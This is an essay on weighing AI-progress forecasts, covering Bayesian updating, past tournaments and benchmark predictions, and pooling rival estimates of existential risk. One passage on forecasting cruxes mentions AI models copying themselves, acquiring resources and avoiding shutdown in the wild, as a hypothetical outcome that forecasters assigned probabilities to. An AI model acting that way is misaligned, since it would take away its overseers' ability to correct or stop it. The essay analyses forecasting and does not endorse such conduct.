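When a new model comes out, its developer typically reports gains on many benchmarks. Suppose there are ten gains, each one and a half times as probable under fast progress as under slow progress. If the same underlying improvement produced all ten, they amount to one result with a ratio of 1.5, which should move a 20% forecast of fast progress to 27%. Multiplying the ten ratios as if the gains were independent would give 58 and move the forecast to 94%. The ratio for a second result should be based on how probable it was under each hypothesis *given the first*. A model that has just improved a lot at one coding test will very probably improve at another, whether progress over the next decade is fast or slow, so the second ratio is close to 1.

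The same caution applies to results that arrive a year apart. AI systems reached silver standard at the Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025, and several got perfect scores in July 2026, as *Hurtling through 2026* reports. Someone who changed their forecast after the gold and expected the trend to continue had already accounted for most of the improvement to perfect scores.

The perfect scores should matter much more to a skeptic who dismissed the gold because the models had failed problem 6. It was reasonable to say in 2025 that problem 6 was the real test. Christiano had singled out the hardest problem in advance and given AI only a 4% chance of solving it. But a skeptic who chose problem 6 only after the gold, and then chose a different test after July 2026, is moving the threshold each time AI meets it.

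In the earlier example, the reader started at 30% and should have moved to 56% if the result appeared and 18% if it didn't. A reader who accepts the failures but decides after every success that the test was too easy will stay at 30% after a success and drop to 18% after a failure. Their forecast will average about 22%, so they can expect to become more skeptical whatever is true. A reader who accepts the successes and explains away the failures will average 38% and drift the other way. After enough rounds, both will be very sure of their views without having learned much.

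Some explanations for a miss are correct, and the August update contains one that might be. *AI 2027* had predicted that the public would pay much more attention to AI by now, but the survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The forecasters call this their biggest error but wonder whether they picked the wrong measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year ago. They were quicker to accept another miss, writing that they would probably have heard by now if China had merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

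An excuse like the one about the survey should reduce how far a miss moves a forecast, but not to zero. Suppose a reader thought there was a 60% chance that public attention had grown, and a 40% chance that the survey was useless and would stay flat regardless. A sound survey would have risen if attention grew and stayed flat if it didn't. A flat result then has a 40% chance if attention grew and a 100% chance if it didn't, so the reader should go from 60% to 38%. The same arithmetic applies to a skeptic who thinks there was a 40% chance that leaked answers would have produced a high score anyway, so the score still counts against the skeptic's view, with a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

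## Scoring past forecasts by skeptics and enthusiasts

A forecaster may have a good excuse for one miss, but one who needs a new excuse every year is probably wrong about something. Checking for this pattern requires collecting forecasts made before the outcome and scoring all of them, including the dull ones. Several groups have done this for AI since 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability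 that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress. Their figures are presumably the probabilities they gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. For a calibrated forecaster, such probabilities would average about 50% over many questions, because results would land above the forecaster's median as often as below it. The experts' four figures average 24.6%, and the superforecasters' average 9.7%.

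The last column is the likelihood ratio in the experts' favor, as in the Olympiad bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would raise an observer's trust in the experts' view of AI from 50% to more than 98% if the results were independent. But the same language models improved at mathematics, exams and reading together, so anyone who underestimated that trend would have missed on all four questions. If the questions all reflect one trend, they amount to a single result, and a fairer value for it is the geometric mean of the ratios (the fourth root of their product), about 2.8 to 1, which raises the observer's trust from 50% to 74%. The true value is probably somewhat higher, since the Olympiad medal came from a later kind of model than the early benchmark gains, but it is much closer to 2.8 than to 65.

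Across all subjects, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

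In both fields, the experts expected technology to move faster than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. One explanation is that specialists generally expect fast progress in their own field, and this happened to make their forecasts more accurate in AI. If so, the experts deserve less credit for special insight into AI than the ratio of 2.8 suggests.

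Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. On the AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate. A good score over all 38 questions therefore partly reflects expecting little to happen, and is weak evidence that someone can recognize when a large change is coming.

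Other contests have ranked the groups differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI risks, describes two that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organized. In the first, which began in 2021, superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In the follow-up for 2023, the survey reports, forecasters underestimated progress again, and experts underestimated it even more.

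### Forecasts that were too fast

The Metaculus platform ran a tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023), which had commissioned the questions, scored the 69 out of 111 that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the crowd's forecasts were not biased in either direction, but they underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance.

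When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to miss by a lot. If forecasts are calibrated, half of results fall below the median forecast and a tenth fall below the 10th percentile, so only one in five of the below-median results should be that low. In this tournament, more than half were. The crowd's ranges were too narrow at the low end, which can't be seen from average bias alone.

The scores were poor overall. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score that gives zero to a forecast that spreads probability evenly over all the allowed answers. The crowd averaged 0.7 in this tournament, compared with about 2.2 on all the platform's questions about quantities. On an earlier, smaller set of AI questions, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged about 1.8, with no evidence of bias.

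Open Philanthropy points out two problems with the obvious reading of these results, that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. The questions about computing power concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on when conference deadlines fall than on how fast the field is growing. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

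### How enthusiasts did on 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 entries. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this was largely a test of the fast-progress view.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
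|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

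The enthusiasts did well on the benchmarks, and the only clear overestimate, a forecast of 88% on SWE-bench, may not have overestimated the models' ability. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had kept scores near 80%, because it knew of error rates of only 5 to 10%. However, OpenAI's February 2026 audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems reject correct solutions. A model that fixed every bug properly could then have scored at most about 84%, which is below the forecast. The OSWorld result also changed after Epoch AI published its review, from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

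Forecasters were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many also said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, whereas actual revenue grew nearly fivefold.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third, graded her own entries on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that people are usually accused of the opposite, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI is. The earlier Metaculus results fit that usual pattern, so anyone who corrected their 2025 forecasts for it would have made the revenue error worse.

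Revenue is still a narrow measure of usefulness because it shows what customers pay, not what they gain. The forecast about public concern was wrong in the opposite direction. A few people gave figures above 5%, some because they expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Forecasters had doubted that models could give people without expertise much help with these weapons. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. A company that sets its own ratings can determine how such questions resolve for reasons unrelated to capability.

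People who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance.

### Checking Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review covers forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself. He concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and which Todd joined in August 2025.

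One of Todd's examples is LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. He forecast a best score of 23% by the end of 2026 and says that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030, from a survey in November and December 2025. Soon after the survey closed, according to the report, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

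The test's makers keep adding new problems, so 33% and 53% may both be correct for different sets or different attempts. Either figure beats the forecast for 2026, but the sets are very small. A reader commented on the institute's article that the hard set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate between about 12% and 62% could plausibly do that. The reader added that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI had already solved. The experts underestimated progress, but it is hard to say by how much.

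On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He reports actual scores of 40% at the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's review, and 94% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the test between those two dates, so the second score probably comes from a different version than the one he was forecasting. His 2026 forecast was still too low, because AI had passed 32% on the old version a year early.

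Todd also says that most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. When the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying forecasters about this on 20 April, the longest horizon on record was 1.5 hours. METR's next update came on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so Todd's April date may be the model's release date. Most panelists probably answered without seeing the new figure. On this question, the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours for December, slightly more than the median expert's 3.4.

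Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December may turn out too high.

Todd's review tends to catch overly cautious forecasts first, a bias he doesn't discuss. He wrote it in October, and many of the forecasts are for the end of December or later. A forecast that was too low can already have failed by October, but one that was too high can't fail until its deadline. Two of his five formal forecasts have missed, both because they predicted progress that was too slow, while the one that might be too fast is still open. The misses are large enough that this bias is unlikely to explain his whole conclusion, and Epoch AI's review, done at the end of the year, found the same large error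 on revenue.

Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued. His approach was reasonable at the time, but a halfway forecast is wrong whichever trend continues. He also assumed that benchmark scores would rise by the same amount each year. If a score has risen from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% three years later, while doubling every year gives 32%. Doubling has to stop as scores approach 100%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

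### Unsolved mathematics

The largest errors concern research mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a result on the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and others had checked it by the next morning. Fortune (2026) describes both results. The Riemann proof followed in November.

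How badly a forecast missed depends on its wording. The LEAP panel was asked about AI that solves *or substantially assists in solving* a Millennium Prize Problem, and Murphy and colleagues report a median expert probability of 60% by 2040. The Riemann proof almost certainly meets that description. Experts who said 60% were right about the direction, but if they assumed the same chance each year, they gave only about a 7% probability that it would happen by November 2026. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected these answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025, after AI had won gold at the Olympiad. Todd gave 7% for December 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

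A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), is still open. It requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge steered Claude's work for months, so the Riemann proof doesn't clearly meet the first condition. Counting it against these forecasters would change the question after the fact.

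The researchers AI Impacts surveys have also moved their forecasts earlier. According to Portfolio, their median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Three revisions in the same direction are a mild sign that these researchers have been reacting too slowly, though different people answer each round.

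### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* contains dozens of dated details, which makes it easier to grade than most fast-progress forecasts. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group thought events were moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

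The scenario came out in April 2025, 33 months before the end of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. At 70–90%, it would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029. These dates assume that the pace stays the same, which the forecasters don't expect.

The average also includes some odd components, such as coding uplift, which scored 17%. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this score was low mainly because the group had revised its estimate of the level of uplift, not because uplift had grown that slowly. The AI Futures Project made its original estimate for early 2025 before METR's trial found that AI was slowing developers down. It now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about equal to that original estimate.

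An example with invented numbers shows how this can distort a grade. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5, a gain of 0.3, and the group now believes it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. The real gain was then 0.2, two-thirds of the predicted gain. But if a grader compares the new end point with the old starting point, the gain is only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted gain. A grader could honestly report either figure, but the first measures the speed of change and the second measures how far the world is from the scenario.

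By contrast, revenue was higher than forecast, even though many readers had considered the scenario extreme. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

Outside graders have sometimes been more generous than the scenario's authors. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's review from autumn 2025, found the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and put progress roughly one month behind. After about six months, a one-month delay means progress at 83% of the predicted pace. The scenario's authors put the pace at 65%, which means a delay of about two months, so the two grades are closer than they seem.

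Graders also need to decide which parts of the scenario to treat as forecasts. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland says his group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as a story with that much detail could be. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely. It would be unfair to count every wrong detail as a failed forecast or to credit the group for the details that came true. Graders can avoid both problems by comparing the scenario's overall pace with actual progress.

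### Named forecasters

Kokotajlo became known partly through an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in 2021. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten, "He got it all right", but immediately listed some misses. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda, which did not appear. Even he was therefore too slow on some developments, though he expected this social effect too soon.

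The scenario was impressive, but Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he had co-written *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and gave this verdict in the post that introduced it. There is also a selection effect, since many people wrote scenarios in 2021 and readers went back to this one because it had aged well. A stricter test would have someone who doesn't know Kokotajlo score every checkable claim in the 2021 text and in other scenarios from that year.

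Company leaders have the worst reputation for hype, and a reader commenting on Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) called them "outrageously motivated" to give early dates. How accurate they appear depends on which of their predictions are counted. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five claims by September and counted one as correct, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The misses include Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But this unsigned website picks "the loudest public predictions", so its success rate of one in five applies to loud claims, not to the leaders' predictions in general.

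The misses by Amodei and Altman also depend on interpretation, while Musk's claim failed on any ordinary reading. If Amodei meant all the world's code, he was far off. If he meant companies like his own, he was late, since Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. Altman's claim depends on what it means for an agent to join the workforce. Programmers were already handing tasks to coding agents in 2025, but by Todd's figures AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of that year. Only a lenient grader could count his claim as correct.

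Todd offers a rule of thumb for such claims. If a leader said that something would happen in six months, a listener who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. The rule doesn't cover longer forecasts, but it could be extended in two natural ways. A forecast of two years would mean two to three years if leaders are up to a year late, or two to six years if events take up to three times as long as they predict.

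Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system that outperforms leading experts in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance. It praises Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with intermediate milestones would have been better. Anthropic gave no probability, so if the prediction turns out wrong, nobody will be able to say how much less to trust the company's judgement.

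Claims with dates are harder to find among skeptics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid success for AI in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw that success, so Marcus deserves a clear miss. In May 2025 Marcus and Davis dismissed a forecast about messy mental tasks. METR's poor results for AI-designed evaluations suggest that they were right about at least some of that work, so Marcus deserves tentative credit there. His best-known claim, that deep learning is hitting a wall, can't be scored because it has no date.

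Some skeptical statements are accurate when people make them but soon become outdated. The forecasting newsletter Telling the Future said in 2025 that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the newsletter's author thinks they are now close, and reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled people on the institute's own test. The author works with a company that sells AI forecasting, and cautions that recent contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. The 2025 statement was probably true, but it wasn't a forecast, and a reader who took it for one would have been surprised within a year.

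The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the skeptic with the most systematic record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and he promised to review them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh review. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has separate headings for what he nearly got wrong and for developments he missed eight years earlier. He grades himself, but he fixed the dates in advance and publishes everything, so anyone can check his grades.

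Brooks retired the tables in mid-2026. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that few dated events remained and that many things had gone in different directions than anyone expected in 2018. The second reason points to a weakness in every scorecard of this kind, since a forecaster can be right about every item on a list that omits the most important development. Brooks will continue his yearly reviews with five new predictions, which now include one on large language models, but he calls them "directional", and such predictions are harder to grade than dated ones.

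### From short-term to long-term accuracy

Forecasts for the next year matter mainly as a guide to whom to trust about the next twenty. The Forecasting Research Institute used the 2022 tournament to check whether accurate short-term forecasters share a view of long-term risk. It found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and forecasts of each long-term risk it examined, and none were statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried about AI as the least accurate quarter.

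This means skeptics can't dismiss fears about AI with the popular argument that the best forecasters don't share them, and enthusiasts can't claim the best forecasters' support either. The same is true of timelines, since Epoch AI found that forecasters with early and late AGI dates were about equally accurate about 2025. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions, because nobody yet knows which long-term forecasts are right.

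The questions that resolve first are also an unrepresentative sample. A question that asks when an event will happen stays open until it does. The Olympiad question closed in July 2025 because AI had won gold, while the tournament's question about the first advanced AI is still open. The date questions settled so far therefore include events that came sooner than expected but leave out those that are taking longer. Questions with a fixed deadline, such as the highest score by the end of a year, don't have this problem, and they show underestimates too.

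More of the tournament's questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favor, more than three times the ratio from the four AI results above. If he doesn't, it will be 99/91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favor.

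## Combining forecasters who still disagree

Even after a reader has scored everyone's past forecasts, several capable people will usually still disagree. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors must agree if their posteriors are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that this rarely helps in practice, because people start with different priors and can't easily make their honest estimates known to everyone. The reader therefore has to decide how much weight to give each person and how to combine their probabilities into one.

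### Weights for experts, insiders and generalists

A record in the same field is the best reason to give a forecaster weight, because forecasting skill transfers poorly between fields. In the 2022 tournament, the experts beat the superforecasters on AI but not on climate technology. Based on the AI results, an observer can give the experts about 74% of the weight and the superforecasters 26% on similar questions, such as test scores over the next few years. Those results are little help in dividing the weight on a question about regulation.

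A forecaster also deserves more weight if they can explain what causes progress and use that explanation to predict what should happen next. Sempere quotes a review of past futurists by the programmer Dan Luu, who found that the accurate ones knew their subject deeply and learned from their errors, while the inaccurate ones applied a few big ideas to everything. AI may be an exception. According to Astral Codex Ten, some specialists suspect that historical base rates have worked less well for AI than one big idea, the "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to the size of its training run. A reader can test whether a forecaster has such an explanation by asking for predictions about the next year and the reasons behind them.

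Insiders have seen things that haven't been published, but this advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Suppose a laboratory's staff use a model six months before the public does. They already know much of the answer to a question about the best model six months from now, but they have seen only one-twentieth of the period covered by a ten-year question. Their access also reveals little about how courts, hospitals or voters will react.

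### Allowing for incentives

AI companies gain customers and investors when people expect fast progress. Safety groups raise money from donors who fear AI, and commentators known for skepticism have subscribers who want more of it. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, gains when people think machines can't replace superforecasters. All of them may be honest and correct, but their statements are weaker evidence the more likely they would be to make them even if they were false.

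Suppose an executive has a 95% chance of announcing that AGI is near if progress is fast, and an 80% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the announcement should raise a 20% forecast of fast progress only to 23%. If the executive doesn't make the announcement, the ratio is 4 in favor of slow progress, and the forecast should fall to 6%. The same arithmetic applies to a safety group that would warn of danger in either case and to a commentator who would dismiss any result.

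Statements against a speaker's interest are therefore more informative. Examples include OpenAI's finding of only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, the AI Futures Project's move to later dates during 2025, and Gary Marcus's praise for the Riemann proof. But a motive to exaggerate isn't evidence for the opposite view, so a reader who completely distrusts an executive should return to the forecast they held before the executive spoke, rather than adopt a more skeptical one.

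Rewards for accuracy in forecasting contests can also push down forecasts of extreme outcomes. Sempere points out that someone who bets on AI producing unimaginable wealth gains little from winning, since everyone would be rich by then. Someone who bets on human extinction would gain little too, since nobody would be left to collect.

### Whether to rely on superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anyone's mind. He would defer to people who have a visible record in the exact field, who come from a field that selects strictly for being right, such as mathematics, or whose arguments hold up. He thinks superforecasters fail all three tests. They have repeatedly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, and they are selected much less strictly than mathematicians. He says the main arguments he has heard from them rest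 on base rates, such as how rarely new technologies have caused extinctions. Larsen considers AI more like a new species than a new technology, which would make that the wrong base rate.

He admits he has spoken to few superforecasters, and he knew of no systematic forecasts by them of real-world effects such as revenue. Todd's review now includes one, for OpenAI and Anthropic, which was too cautious, but not wildly so.

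Their defenders reply that many questions about AI involve technical progress, regulation and adoption, and that nobody has a record in all three. On this view, the reader starts from the superforecasters' estimate and moves some distance away from it because specialists have a better record on benchmarks. The defenders also warn against the common mistake of concluding that, because no expert is reliable, one's own opinion deserves the weight instead.

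Sempere warns that predicting no change scores well until it fails. His warning applies especially to superforecasters, since most of their record comes from short-term questions in a fairly stable period. The answer also depends on which superforecasters one asks, because Sempere's own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its 2022 tournament.

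There is little evidence about how well anyone forecasts over long ranges. In research that Sempere cites, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert accuracy declined toward chance about five years out. A later study of slow-moving political variables over 25 years found an average squared error (a *Brier score*) of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. That result is more encouraging, but always answering 8% for events that happen 8% of the time would also score about 0.07. The experts did beat simple extrapolation on some types of question.

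Larsen's argument is strongest for forecasts of AI capability and weakest for forecasts of what governments and markets will do. A reader can therefore give specialists most of the weight on when AI will automate research, and give superforecasters more weight on what happens to employment in the following two years.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

One explanation for the disagreement is that superforecasters haven't studied the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The skeptics doubted this danger, but they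 may still have expected fast progress.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and met opponents in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two groups' median odds fell from about 330 to about 210.

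Even that movement was partly a response to the news, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The participants may have been more stubborn than people in other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the institute's study in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

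The groups disagreed much less about the pace of progress. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed on what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. So neither the skeptics' 0.12% nor the concerned group's 20% is evidence of how soon AGI will arrive.

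### Which questions would change their minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. The best crux for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The skeptics gave this a 1% chance and would raise their risk forecast tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance and would become slightly less worried if it hadn't happened by 2030. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

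Another crux was whether the computation needed for a leading result in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month. Both groups would treat that as a sign that AI was improving itself. The two questions run until 2030, so a reader can still use them.

We now largely know the answers to two of the less important questions. The first was whether people using AI would find the key pieces of a solution to a famous mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann proof almost certainly qualifies. The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in the skeptics' favor. The second was whether an AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. AI systems seem to have reached roughly that level already. The concerned group had given this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%,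 a ratio of 1.7 in the concerned group's favor. Together the two results barely favor either side.

The mathematical and forecasting results should also have little effect on the risk forecasts. The median skeptic had expected to go from 0.10% to 0.12% after the first and to 0.20% after the second. Even if American economic growth averaged 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, the median member of each group would not change their forecast.

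These conditional answers can change a lot when forecasters spend more time on them. One question was about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if both disasters happened. When the group answered again, with about an hour for the question, the median was 17%, below the 25% they had started with.

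### A pilot survey about the pace of research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about progress more directly in a 2025 pilot survey. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute (the combined gain from larger training runs and better algorithms) would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts all had some experience of forecasting AI, and most had done technical research or held a relevant degree.

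The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, closing most of the gap. A similar assumption about day-long research tasks had no such effect, because many participants already expected AI to master those by 2027.

Oddly, nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. If experts think automated research would cause the acceleration, strong evidence of automated research should raise their forecast by more than half a point. With only eight experts, the median can hide large changes by individuals, and METR warns that some of its summary figures are fragile for this reason.

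The survey also asked about extreme social effects, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. For all four events, the experts' median forecasts were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed that AI research would accelerate threefold or tenfold, because the superforecasters doubted that faster research would overcome physical obstacles and human intervention so quickly. Month-long research projects are therefore worth watching for anyone undecided about the pace of AI research, but they won't settle the disagreement over its effects.

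### Two ways to pool the forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts of 20% and 0.12% is to average them, which gives about 10%. The alternative is to take the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, and the square root of their product is 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%. This is about a sixth of the simple average.

The average suits a reader who thinks one group understands AI and the other doesn't, but can't tell which. If each group has a 50% chance of being right, the overall probability is half of 20% plus half of 0.12%. The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and that each group's odds are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

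| Forecasts and weights | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12%, equal weights | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.12%, with 74% of the weight on the concerned group | 14.8% | 5.9% |
| 20% and 0.0000001%, equal weights | 10.0% | 0.0016% |

The last row uses the lowest forecast that any skeptic gave at the start of the study. One forecast that low can pull the geometric mean almost to zero, so the geometric mean is only safe to use if everyone has carefully considered their tiny probabilities. The average has the opposite weakness, because it hardly changes whether the skeptic said one in a thousand or one in a billion. The weights in the middle row come from forecasts of AI benchmarks, so that row is only an illustration.

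The average is easier to defend for this disagreement because the groups' forecasts look more like the results of rival theories than noisy estimates of one quantity. The institute found that the groups had different views of how the world changes. The skeptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other animals when humans arrived.

The rules also respond differently to new evidence. If both groups triple their odds, the geometric mean triples too, so a reader gets the same result by pooling before or after the update. A reader who uses the average also has to give more weight to whichever group thought the evidence was more likely.

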